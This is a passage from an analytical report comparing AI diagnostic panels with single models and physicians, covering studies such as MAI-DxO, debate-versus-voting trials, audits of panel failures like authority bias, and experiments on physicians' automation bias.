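The 2025 study compared MAI-DxO with 21 generalist physicians, who were right 19.9% of the time. The physicians could not use search engines or other reference material, partly because the cases are online. A later version of the research, which *Science* published in October 2026, allowed reference materials. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of the 304 journal cases and the physicians on 36.1%. On another 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO was right on 80.3% and the physicians on 46.8%.

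Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026) points out that the comparison did not include the specialists or whole teams who normally handle patients as difficult as those in the journal cases. Even a fair comparison with physicians would not show whether a hospital should buy a panel or a single recommender, because that depends on how the panel compares with the same model working alone.

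| Model and cases | Alone | In the five roles |
|---|---|---|
| o3, journal cases (2025 study) | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5, journal cases | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5, journal cases | 72% | almost 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, journal cases | 46.4% | almost 69% |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | about 85% | about 85% |

Nori and colleagues report the figures for o3. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* gives those for GPT-5 and Gemini, and Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* gives those for GPT-5.5.

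Most of GPT-5's lead over the physicians on the journal cases came from the model itself, which was about 43 percentage points ahead on its own. The panel added about four more. For o3, the panel's gain of 3.3 points amounts to about ten of the 304 cases, too few to rule out chance. The panel's clearer benefit with these two models was a lower average estimated cost of testing, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 for o3 and from $8,400 to about $5,400 for GPT-5. Fewer tests would also spare patients some discomfort and risk, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

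Nori and colleagues did get significantly higher accuracy from o3, 85.5%, by running several panels independently and having another panel choose the final diagnosis. This method adds pooling to discussion, so the gain can't be attributed to discussion alone. The cost of the tests also rose back to $7,184.

The best evidence for the panel comes from GPT-5.5, a strong model that gained almost 15 points. Oddly, though, GPT-5.5 scored lower than the older GPT-5 when both worked alone. The single models had only a short, basic prompt, while the panel had detailed instructions to track several hypotheses, look for contrary evidence and weigh the cost of each test. GPT-5.5 may have investigated poorly without such instructions. Giving one agent all five sets of instructions, with no other agents to consult, would help settle this. If it did as well as the panel, the benefit would come from the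 instructions rather than the discussion.

The panel made almost no difference on the emergency cases. Microsoft's explanation is that gains shrink as a system approaches the highest possible score. This is plausible because some of the recorded diagnoses were wrong. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the unreviewed cases contain as many errors, even a perfect diagnostician would be marked wrong on many of them, and 85% may be close to the highest possible score. The emergency cases also include only admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and exclude those who went straight to intensive care, so Ms. Kim might well not have qualified.

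The journal cases have a similar gap, since every patient in them has a disease worth publishing. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often the system finds a disease in someone who is healthy or has a minor illness.

### Opinions before and after a joint review

*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) looked more directly at what a joint discussion adds, by scoring opinions from before and after it. The study used eight models and 300 resolved cases, also from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, a model wrote a separate opinion in each of several specialist roles, then combined them all into one report through rounds of review and revision. The researchers ran everything both in free text and in a structured form.

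Physicians rated reports on 110 of the cases, and the researchers used these ratings to calibrate an AI judge. The judge then scored 3,040 final reports on the other 190 cases, one for each combination of case, model and format. The scoring criteria included factual grounding, reasoning, treatment plans and safety, because a second opinion can name the right disease and still give bad advice.

In the structured format, the joint report scored higher than the leading specialist's earlier opinion on all five criteria that applied to both. The largest improvements were in identifying the most important problems, keeping to the facts of the case and reasoning coherently. Quality depended more on the model than on the format. The best model, GPT-5.6-Sol, also needed the fewest rounds to reach consensus.

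This is better evidence for joint review than a comparison with physicians would be, but it doesn't show why the reports improved. The final report drew on every role's opinion and on repeated revision, whereas the leading specialist's opinion was one role's single attempt. A model that revised its own opinion several times without input from other agents might improve as much. Bokov and colleagues recognize this and cite earlier studies in which models improved by criticizing their own answers, or by answering repeatedly and voting, with no exchange between agents.

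They also cite a large benchmark of clinical agent systems by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which the systems were only moderately more accurate than a model working alone. The systems used more than ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and took more than twice as long.

### Giving the single model the same budget

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested whether the extra computation alone could explain a panel's gains, using a budget-matched comparison with 23 small models from eleven developers. In the debates, three copies of a model each answered a question, read the others' answers and could revise their own. After three rounds, a majority vote gave the final answer. This report calls that kind of "debate" an AI panel, since nobody assigns the copies opposing sides.

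Three agents answering in three rounds produce nine answers. In the matched control, the same model therefore answered the question nine times independently, and a majority vote decided the final answer. The results below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the 23 models.

| Task | One answer | Three agents, three rounds | Nine answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
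| School mathematics problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic multiple choice | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Discussion added four percentage points (first two columns), but the model could have gained as much by answering nine times and voting (third column). Voting was ahead by 2.3 points on commonsense questions, and the differences on the other tasks were small enough to be chance. Discussion also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because every agent had to reread the others' answers in each round.

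The agents corrected each other, changing wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse in every condition. Nearly all of the benefit came from the first exchange. Voting achieved the same benefit with less computation.

Using different models did not make discussion better than voting. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and found that discussion scored about one point lower on average than a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. Giving the agents distinct personalities also reduced accuracy, but the personalities were deliberately strange, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so the result may not apply to medical panels with roles such as kidney specialist.

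None of the tasks was clinical, the models were small by current standards, and the questions came with all the information the agents would get. A panel like MAI-DxO has to decide which information to ask for, and nine independent final answers can't make up for failing to order the right test. To use as much computation as the panel, the single model would have to run the whole investigation several times and vote on the outcome. Ferreira and colleagues also mention that debate has done best in studies where the debaters know something the judge doesn't, which their own experiment did not test.

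They found a technical problem that could bias other studies against panels. A long discussion can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, and the software may then cut some of it off without warning. Discussion appeared to be 1.8 points worse than voting until they corrected this, after which the two were level. A medical panel working through a long patient record could easily run into the same limit.

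### Medical systems that report a gain from debate

Lu and Su (2026) report in *Dialectic-Med* a clear gain from adversarial argument on questions about medical images rather than written cases. A "proponent" agent proposes a diagnosis. An "opponent" describes what the image should show if the diagnosis were wrong, then uses a specially trained component to search the image for those signs. A "mediator" evaluates the objection and specifies what the proponent should reconsider.

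In their example, the proponent proposes pneumonia because the chest X-ray is hazy. The opponent finds that the left side of the diaphragm sits too high, which suggests the lung has lost volume. The mediator accepts this, and the diagnosis changes to atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

With GPT-4o in all three roles, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 78.2% on a standard set of radiology questions and from 65.0% to 72.5% on a harder set about chest X-rays. With GPT-5.1, it rose by 4.1 and 8.2 percentage points on the same sets. Three radiologists who did not know which system had written each explanation also rated the debate system's explanations as more faithful to the images.

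Lu and Su then removed parts of the GPT-4o system to find out which ones mattered:

| Version | Radiology questions | Chest X-ray questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78.2% | 72.5% |
| No opponent | 72.9% | 67.0% |
| Opponent argues but cannot search the image | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Single agent, as given in this test | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o alone, as given in the main results | 74.3% | 65.0% |

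The last two rows both appear to describe one model reasoning step by step, yet their scores on the radiology questions differ by 7.8 points. Debate adds almost 12 points over the lower score and 4 over the higher one, so the smaller gain is safer to quote.

The middle rows are stronger evidence against debate itself. Adding an opponent that argued without searching the image produced worse results than using no opponent, and worse results than GPT-4o alone in the main results table. The benefit seems to come from a tool that finds relevant evidence. Lu and Su conclude that text-only debate is inadequate for this work because the agents invent plausible objections.

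The study also lacks a control matched for token use. The full system used 3.8 times as many tokens as GPT-4o alone, so the natural comparison would be a vote among about four GPT-4o answers. Lu and Su limited all the multi-agent systems to three turns, which makes those systems comparable with each other but not with a single model. Their results are good evidence that it helps to look at the image again with a specific doubt in mind, but much weaker evidence that two agents have to argue about it.

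*Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer test of debate about written material, using real patients' hospital records. Its system, DxChain, first summarizes the patient's acute problems, chronic conditions and risks. It then plans the investigation, predicting what each test will show and revising the plan if a result conflicts with the prediction. If a diagnosis remains uncertain, an "angel" agent argues for it, a "devil" agent argues against it, and a judge decides whether to keep, change or drop it.

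Lv and colleagues added the stages one at a time on 1,000 heart patients to see what each contributed. GPT-4.1-mini alone got the main diagnosis right 74.1% of the time. The summary raised this to 75.4%, and the planning stage raised it to 86.7%. With the debate added, it was 86.3%, or four fewer correct main diagnoses.

The debate did improve the rest of the list. Heart patients in this dataset had about 14 recorded diagnoses each, and a score that penalizes both missed and extra diagnoses rose from 44.5 to 47.5 out of 100. This could help a physician who is worried about overlooking a second condition, but it would do little for one who has the main diagnosis wrong.

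Lv and colleagues also ran four earlier medical panels on the heart patients and on 2,400 patients with abdominal disease, using two different underlying models. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the panel was less accurate on the main diagnosis than its own model working alone, in one case by almost 20 points. The panels did list more of the patients' other conditions. Researchers may not tune rival systems as carefully as their own, so some of the losses could be exaggerated. Still, the panels used more computation than the single models and usually did not improve the main diagnosis.

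### Cost and delay

Computing costs are unlikely to stop a hospital from using a panel. Nori and colleagues put the computing cost of MAI-DxO at about $0.15 per case, compared with several thousand dollars for tests. Even a tenfold increase would be small if the panel avoided one unnecessary scan. Cost matters more for a system that checks every prescription or routine X-ray, because there are many cases and little to save on each.

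Delay could matter more. If a single model answers in ten seconds, a panel that takes twice as long is still fast enough for most decisions. But the wait grows with every round of discussion, and Lu and Su warn that their system may be too slow for emergency triage. Doing tests one after another causes a much longer delay than the computation does. In the simulation, the Gatekeeper returns a blood culture result as quickly as a blood pressure reading, although a laboratory may need days for the culture. MAI-DxO's scores include the price of each test but not the time spent waiting, so a plan that looks economical could be a poor one for Ms. Kim.

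The hybrid confirmation tree uses very little computation, but it needs a second clinician whenever the first disagrees with the AI, and one may be hard to find on a night shift.

### No physician used the answers

In the tests of pooled lists and panels, physicians took part as competitors, voters or graders. None had to make a decision after reading a pooled list or a panel's conclusion. Zöller and colleagues suggest testing next whether a pooled list changes the final diagnosis of the physician who reads it.

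MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the journal cases, so it misdiagnosed about 51 of the 304 patients. Each wrong diagnosis would reach a physician after a series of tests and a discussion in which Dr. Challenger had tried to refute it. The accuracy scores don't show whether the physician would use the record of that discussion to find the mistake or assume that the panel had already done the checking.

Microsoft is preparing a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who consent will talk to the system alongside their usual care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This will test the system on real patients, but it will not show what doctors would decide after reading the panel's advice.

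## What agreement inside an AI panel is worth

Agreement among all the agents on an AI panel doesn't always mean that several reviewers checked the case independently, though a physician may assume so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two ways that agents can reach a false consensus. Agents that run on the same model can share a mistake before they read each other's answers. Agents can also start with different answers and move towards the apparent majority, even when it is wrong. Researchers can't tell from the final answer whether either has happened, so they have to read the discussion.

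### An audit of 14,400 cases

Zhu and colleagues did this by applying an audit method called MedAgentAudit to six published designs for medical AI panels. In a typical design, one agent summarizes the specialist agents' opinions, the specialists review the summary, and they go through further rounds if they disagree. The panels answered multiple-choice questions from six public datasets. Three contain only text: MedQA (questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam), a harder set of specialist exam questions, and a set of questions about research abstracts. The other three contain questions about pathology or radiology images.

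The researchers collected 3,600 transcripts. A language model labelled the errors in 720 of them, and two clinical experts merged the labels into a list of ten recurring failures. Two experts then independently read another 360 transcripts and found no failure that was missing from the list. The researchers then ran the panels on 14,400 cases, using four models for the text questions and four for the images. Gemini 3 Flash audited each discussion for the ten failures at set points, without intervening.

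| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat their initial views without adding anything | 98.42% |
| An agent lacks the specialist reasoning its role calls for | 42.73% |
| The final answer relies on an agent's title or style instead of the evidence (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| The panel includes the wrong specialties for the question | 22.71% |
| The panel changes its answer between rounds without new evidence | 18.53% |
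| An agent misreads or invents a finding | 16.63% |
| Agents leave a factual conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
| The summary treats incompatible reasons as agreement | 5.48% |
| A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.11% |
| An agent ignores the image or the question | 4.59% |

Some of these rates cover only the cases where the failure could occur. For example, a panel can't contradict itself between rounds if it has only one round.

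Medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's judgements, 200 in which it had reported a failure and 200 in which it had not. They rejected 48 of the reported failures and found six that it had missed, so the higher rates in the table are probably overestimates. The auditor, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the model used for the agents in some of the panels, and it may have judged those agents leniently.

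### What the failures look like

A question about whether an ultrasound scan helps a doctor put a tube into the large vein in a patient's neck shows the most common failure. According to the abstract, the scan made no difference for 188 patients and helped the other 52, so the correct answer was "maybe". Three agents concentrated on the 52 and answered "yes". A "radiology" agent then reviewed their summary, repeated their point and added general remarks about good practice. The panel unanimously gave the wrong answer, even though the abstract reported that the scan made no difference for most patients.

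The 98.42% figure calls for caution because it counts a case even if its discussion contains only one repetition. Some repetition is also harmless, since a panel that starts with the right answer has little to add. Review can also correct a wrong answer. On another question, about whether inserting breathing tubes is less effective in a helicopter, one agent first answered "no" because the success rates did not differ significantly. On review, it changed its answer to "yes", the correct one, on the grounds that 30 attempts were too few to dismiss two tubes placed in the gullet by mistake.

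Authority bias means that the agent writing the summary accepts a claim because of another agent's title, or because the answer is longer and more technical, without checking it. In one case, a baby was well at birth but developed vomiting, seizures and jaundice after starting solid food. The "paediatrics", "genetics" and "neonatology" agents all diagnosed galactosaemia, an inability to process a sugar in milk. The summary cited the agreement of "all three specialists" and added that neonatology supported the diagnosis. But the baby had tolerated feeding from birth, and with galactosaemia, milk would have caused symptoms much earlier. The correct diagnosis was an inherited intolerance of fructose, a sugar in fruit.

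How often this happened depended heavily on the model. On text questions, the rate was about 3% for panels that used GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, and 34% for those that used the much smaller Qwen-3. On images, it ranged from 23% to 64%. Authority bias appeared in 35% of first-round summaries and 69% of third-round ones. Harder cases may explain much of that increase, because panels usually reach a third round only when they can't agree. The third-round figure also comes from only 96 summaries, compared with about 4,800 for the first round.

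In a question about a brain scan, a wrong majority overrode a correct minority. The "radiology" agent reported that the fluid-filled spaces in the brain were enlarged, while the "cardiology" and "internal medicine" agents reported that they were normal. The agent writing the summary acknowledged that imaging expertise mattered here but went with the majority. On a pelvic scan, another panel followed its "radiology" agent against two others. Neither panel looked at its image again, though doing so could have settled the dispute.

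The 5.11% rate for this failure understates how often panels overruled correct dissenters, because it is a share of all audited cases, including the many in which no agent had correctly dissented. In second- and third-round summaries and decisions, where disagreement is more common, the rate was 17% to 19%.

Discussion can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. One agent correctly identified part of a skull in a photograph but described the specimen's paper label as a surgical clamp. In later rounds, the agents reasoned as if the photograph showed an operation, and they all agreed on a wrong answer.

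### Mixed results for accuracy

The panels did not make up for these failures by being more accurate than single models. Zhu and colleagues also gave each model the same questions on its own, which allows 144 comparisons between a panel and its own model working alone. The panel did better in 57, the same in 17 and worse in 70, and scored about 0.4 percentage points lower on average.

Most comparisons used only 100 questions, so small differences mean little, but some patterns were consistent. On the specialist exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 66% alone and between 69% and 73% in the six panel designs. On the research abstracts, GPT-5.2 scored 77% alone and between 67% and 72% in the panels. The single models had to give one short, direct answer, so the panels had the advantage of more computation.

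### Eight identical wrong answers

The panels in that audit had a chance to disagree, but Wang and colleagues concentrated on questions where no disagreement ever appears. Their system asks one model the same question eight times. If the answers differ, the model writes search queries about the points they disagree on, and the system retrieves medical documents. The model then reads the documents and its earlier answers, and answers eight more times. The system stops when all eight answers match, or after eight rounds.

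On MedQA, the eight answers matched immediately for 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On the harder specialist exam questions, the answers matched immediately 29% of the time, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

One question described a patient who developed a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia after a week in hospital with a stroke. All eight answers were *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia outside hospitals. None took account of the week in hospital, which pointed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, though some of the reasoning was careful and one explanation methodically ruled out tuberculosis.

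Counting votes cannot reveal such a mistake, so the researchers tried two other checks. One tests whether the reasons behind the vote support each other. If the shared answer rests on correct knowledge, the eight explanations should give the same reason, whereas a shared misconception may produce a different justification each time. A program picks out the concluding sentences of each explanation. For every pair of conclusions, a second language model estimates the probability that each follows from the other, and the program keeps the lower estimate. The score is the average over all 28 pairs.

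The other check tests whether the vote survives opposing evidence:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against the unanimous answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with these documents in view. Its instructions are to take them seriously but to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.
4. The score is the share of new answers that match the original one.

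For the stroke patient, one query was about common causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. All eight new answers switched to *Staphylococcus aureus*.

That case was unusually successful. On MedQA, most of the eight answers changed in 14.0% of the unanimous votes that were wrong and 4.2% of those that were right. The evidence itself seems to have caused the changes, because the challenging instructions had no effect without documents, and unrelated documents had almost no effect.

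The check is weak if a changed answer is treated simply as a warning of error. At these percentages, about 14 of the 100 wrong answers would change, along with about 27 of the 646 right ones. Two-thirds of the warnings would therefore be false, and 86 wrong answers would raise no warning. A physician who knew only that an answer had survived the challenge would still face a 12% chance that it was wrong, compared with 13.4% before the check.

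### How well the checks separate right from wrong

The scores contain more information than a yes-or-no alarm. Wang and colleagues summarize each score by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. That probability is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one.

Over all the MedQA questions, agreement in the final round scored 0.512, which is almost useless. This is to be expected, because the system keeps going until its answers match. The prompts for later rounds also include an instruction to aim for less uncertainty, which encourages the model to converge whether or not it is right. A combined score based on the whole discussion reached 0.696, so it would rank a right answer above a wrong one about 70% of the time.

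Most of that improvement doesn't require any analysis of the discussion. The share of answers that agreed in the first round gave 0.677 by itself. That share doesn't help when all eight agree immediately. The two new checks are more valuable on those questions, where together they gave 0.685.

A hospital could use such a score to decide which unanimous answers to withhold from physicians. In one test, the researchers set a threshold meant to keep the error rate among released answers below 15%. The system released 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of those were wrong. Emergency medicine had the worst results of the specialties they examined, with errors in 26% of its unanimous answers and 19% of those released. These figures come from only 42 questions, but they are not reassuring for a patient like Ms. Kim.

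All three models in the study were small, with about 8 billion parameters each (the numbers a model learns in training). A leading model would probably make fewer mistakes on MedQA, and even a small model with medical training was wrong in only 6.2% of its unanimous answers. Researchers still need to test how often a leading model is unanimously wrong about real patients, and whether these checks would catch those errors. The opposing-evidence check took about two minutes per question, which is slow for an emergency.

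### The same answer for different reasons

Agents can agree on a treatment but disagree about why it works. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate this with atropine, a drug for a dangerously slow heartbeat. Three agents all recommend it but give different explanations: it stimulates receptors that speed up the heart, it blocks receptors that slow the heart down, or it stops an enzyme from breaking down a chemical messenger. Only the second is right, and a drug that worked in the third way would tend to slow the heart further.

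Wang and Yang tested panels of three copies of one model and compared the explanations of agents that gave the same answer. On 499 questions for which experts had written out the reasoning, contradictions fell from 14.4% to 5.4% of the compared steps after the agents read each other's responses. But the explanations became less similar in meaning, and covered fewer of the experts' points than those of agents that answered independently. Accuracy did not change. On MedQA, the loss of alignment was negligible.

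The fall in contradictions may not be real. On about 14% of the questions, no two agents gave the same answer after the discussion, so the researchers had to leave those questions out. Under the worst-case assumption about them, the fall disappears, although the explanations are still less aligned than those of independent agents.

It is also debatable how much it matters whether the advisers' reasons align. If one physician suspects heart failure from a scan and another from a blood test, their agreement is more convincing because their reasons differ. Different reasons are a problem when they can't all be true, as with atropine. Similar reasons can also all be wrong. Wang and Yang found that the explanations became much more alike when each agent had to name a medical fact behind every claim and say whether it accepted the others' claims. But accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, which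 could be due to chance.

Explanations from different models overlap very little too. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had them list the main clinical concepts behind each answer. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but had only 8.8% of their listed concepts in common. The overlap was also only 3% to 14% when the same model answered the same question repeatedly, so much of the difference between models is probably variation in what a model happens to mention.

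Bolla and colleagues also removed the listed concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time, so a stated reason may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Another explanation is that a good diagnosis rests on several findings, so removing one should not change it. This might be why correct answers changed less often than wrong ones.

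### Decisions that divide physicians

Some clinical decisions have no single right answer, and unanimous advice can hide this. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the doctor can keep a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or let them leave. Twenty-five US physicians chose an option in every case, and 12 models each answered every case ten times.

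The physicians were often divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. But in 82% of the cases, a typical model made the same choice at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent when the physicians disagreed. So if Ms. Kim's physician asked one model ten times whether to give more fluid and got the same answer each time, that would not mean that ten colleagues would agree.

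Asking different models may be more informative. Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and each physician gave to four values, including patient autonomy. The models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but they were not a representative panel of doctors. Four of the models, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

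The models' explanations usually mentioned the values on both sides before recommending one option, so a physician would learn more about the dilemma from reading one explanation than from counting ten identical recommendations.

### What a physician can infer

Agreement is better evidence when it comes early. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 13.4% of answers were wrong when all eight matched immediately, but 58.2% were wrong when they first matched in the fourth round. The questions that took longer were presumably harder, so the extra rounds didn't necessarily cause the errors. Either way, for a physician who has only the result, agreement after four rounds is a warning that the case is difficult, even though that much discussion sounds thorough.

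A split panel is a reason to look at the case again, but not a reason to side with the minority. As the jury theorem implies, large panels often split even when the majority is right. Dissent is most useful when it concerns something the physician can check. If one agent objects to giving Ms. Kim more fluid because of the crackles in her lungs, her physician can listen to her chest again. If the agents agree on the facts but disagree about what matters most, the physician may need to ask the patient.

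How much to trust a unanimous panel also depends on which models are in it. Zhu and colleagues, and Wang and Yang, studied panels made up of copies of one model, and the eight-answer system also used copies of one model. The results from all three are a good reason not to treat agreement between copies as a second opinion. Agreement between different models that answer separately is somewhat stronger evidence, but Kohli's test of nine models showed that they share mistakes too.

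These audits don't show what happens when different models discuss a patient. Mixed panels should be less likely to start with a shared mistake, but the models could still conform to the majority after reading each other's answers. The safest design would probably record each model's answer before the discussion, so that the physician can see which models changed their answers and whether any new evidence justified the change.

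## What one AI adviser does to physicians' decisions

Several AI advisers are worth the extra cost and delay only if physicians make better decisions with them than with one. Trials of a single adviser provide the baseline for that comparison.

### A copilot that listens to the consultation

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a system that follows a consultation and suggests diagnoses as the physician and patient talk. Thirteen family physicians in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model, which worked from 40 vignettes that the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the physician saw a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggested questions and examinations. In the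 other 120, the physician worked without the system. After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses, which three other family physicians marked without knowing whether the AI had been used.

Physicians submitted a list of diagnoses that included the correct one in 65% of consultations without the copilot and 75% with it. Adjusted for differences between physicians and between cases, the gain was 12.3 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 23. The physician's first diagnosis was right 50.8% of the time without the copilot and 56.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Listing the right disease is still useful at this stage, because the list determines which tests the physician orders next. Consultations took about 35 seconds longer with the copilot.

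The physicians without the copilot could not look anything up, so the trial compared AI with no help at all. The authors' listed affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the system.

The benefit seemed to come from the harder half of the cases. The copilot added 44 points in the hardest quarter and 31 in the next hardest. It made no clear difference in the third quarter, and physicians did 8 points worse with it in the easiest. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers rated difficulty by how often physicians without the copilot got a case wrong in this same experiment, and each case had only about three such attempts. A case that two physicians missed through bad luck would count as hard, and the next physicians would probably do better on it with or without AI.

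### No clear gain over ordinary reference tools

An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 US physicians to use either their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, or those resources plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning, final diagnoses and proposed next steps.

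The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a plausible range from 4 points worse to 8 points better. Sánchez points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had it would have done better by copying its answers. It may have done better alone partly because the researchers had carefully refined its prompt, while the physicians wrote their own, and 16 of the 25 used such chatbots less than once a month, if at all. The physicians may also have rejected good suggestions, which would be under-reliance, but the trial did not measure this. According to Medical Economics, a *JAMA* essay describes a wider pattern in which AI that is consistently better than people alone also tends to beat people who use AI.

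Training in AI literacy might help physicians. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which a course raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. The same research group then examined what trained physicians do when the AI's advice is wrong.

### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, conventional references or both. Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations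 for three of the six vignettes.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases when the advice was error-free and 76.1% when it contained planted errors.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If that group did as well as the other group on those three cases, it scored only about 62% on the three with errors. Some physicians also never saw the errors, because only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

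Training did not remove the harm, but the trial cannot show whether it reduced the harm, because every participant had taken the course. In a later trial from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the same group tested whether a warning signal would help 72 AI-trained physicians.

### Experience helps, but not always enough

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

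| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were right, and experience made a large difference only when the suggestions were wrong. A hospital that checked only its radiologists' average accuracy with a good AI system could therefore easily miss how differently they would handle the system's mistakes.

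*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers reported none in 19 of 30 readings, with or without it. Experience may completely protect readers from being misled by the AI on some tasks, although 30 readings are too few to be sure.

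An AI system can also mislead physicians by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of cancers that the AI had failed to flag. The typical reader found 71% of them without AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time with AI. They apparently took the absence of a mark as a sign that there was nothing to find. The study had only ten readers and an unusually large number of AI errors, as Sánchez notes, but it is direct evidence of the error of omission.

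### Wrong advice from a colleague

Physicians are also misled by advice they believe came from a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with written advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as coming from an AI system and the others as coming from an experienced radiologist.

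Both groups of physicians were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and labelling the advice as coming from AI made no significant difference to their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but this distrust did not make them more accurate. Asking physicians how sceptical they feel is therefore a risky way to judge a safeguard.

Physicians varied widely in how well they diagnosed the cases with wrong advice. Among the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. With only two such cases per person, some of this variation must be luck. None of the personal characteristics measured, including experience, predicted who would be misled.

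More encouragingly, physicians were less confident in their diagnoses when those diagnoses were wrong. Some who followed bad advice may already have had doubts, which a dissenting second adviser could strengthen.

### Explanations that did not help

The Hospitalist reports on a trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) that tested whether seeing why an AI system gave its answer helps clinicians notice when it is wrong. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

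Without AI, participants' judgements were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Some participants also saw an explanation showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. The biased model's explanations highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, which the researchers expected participants to notice. Accuracy with these explanations was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between 11.3 and 9.1 could be due to chance.

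Explanations for good predictions may not add much either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a visual explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

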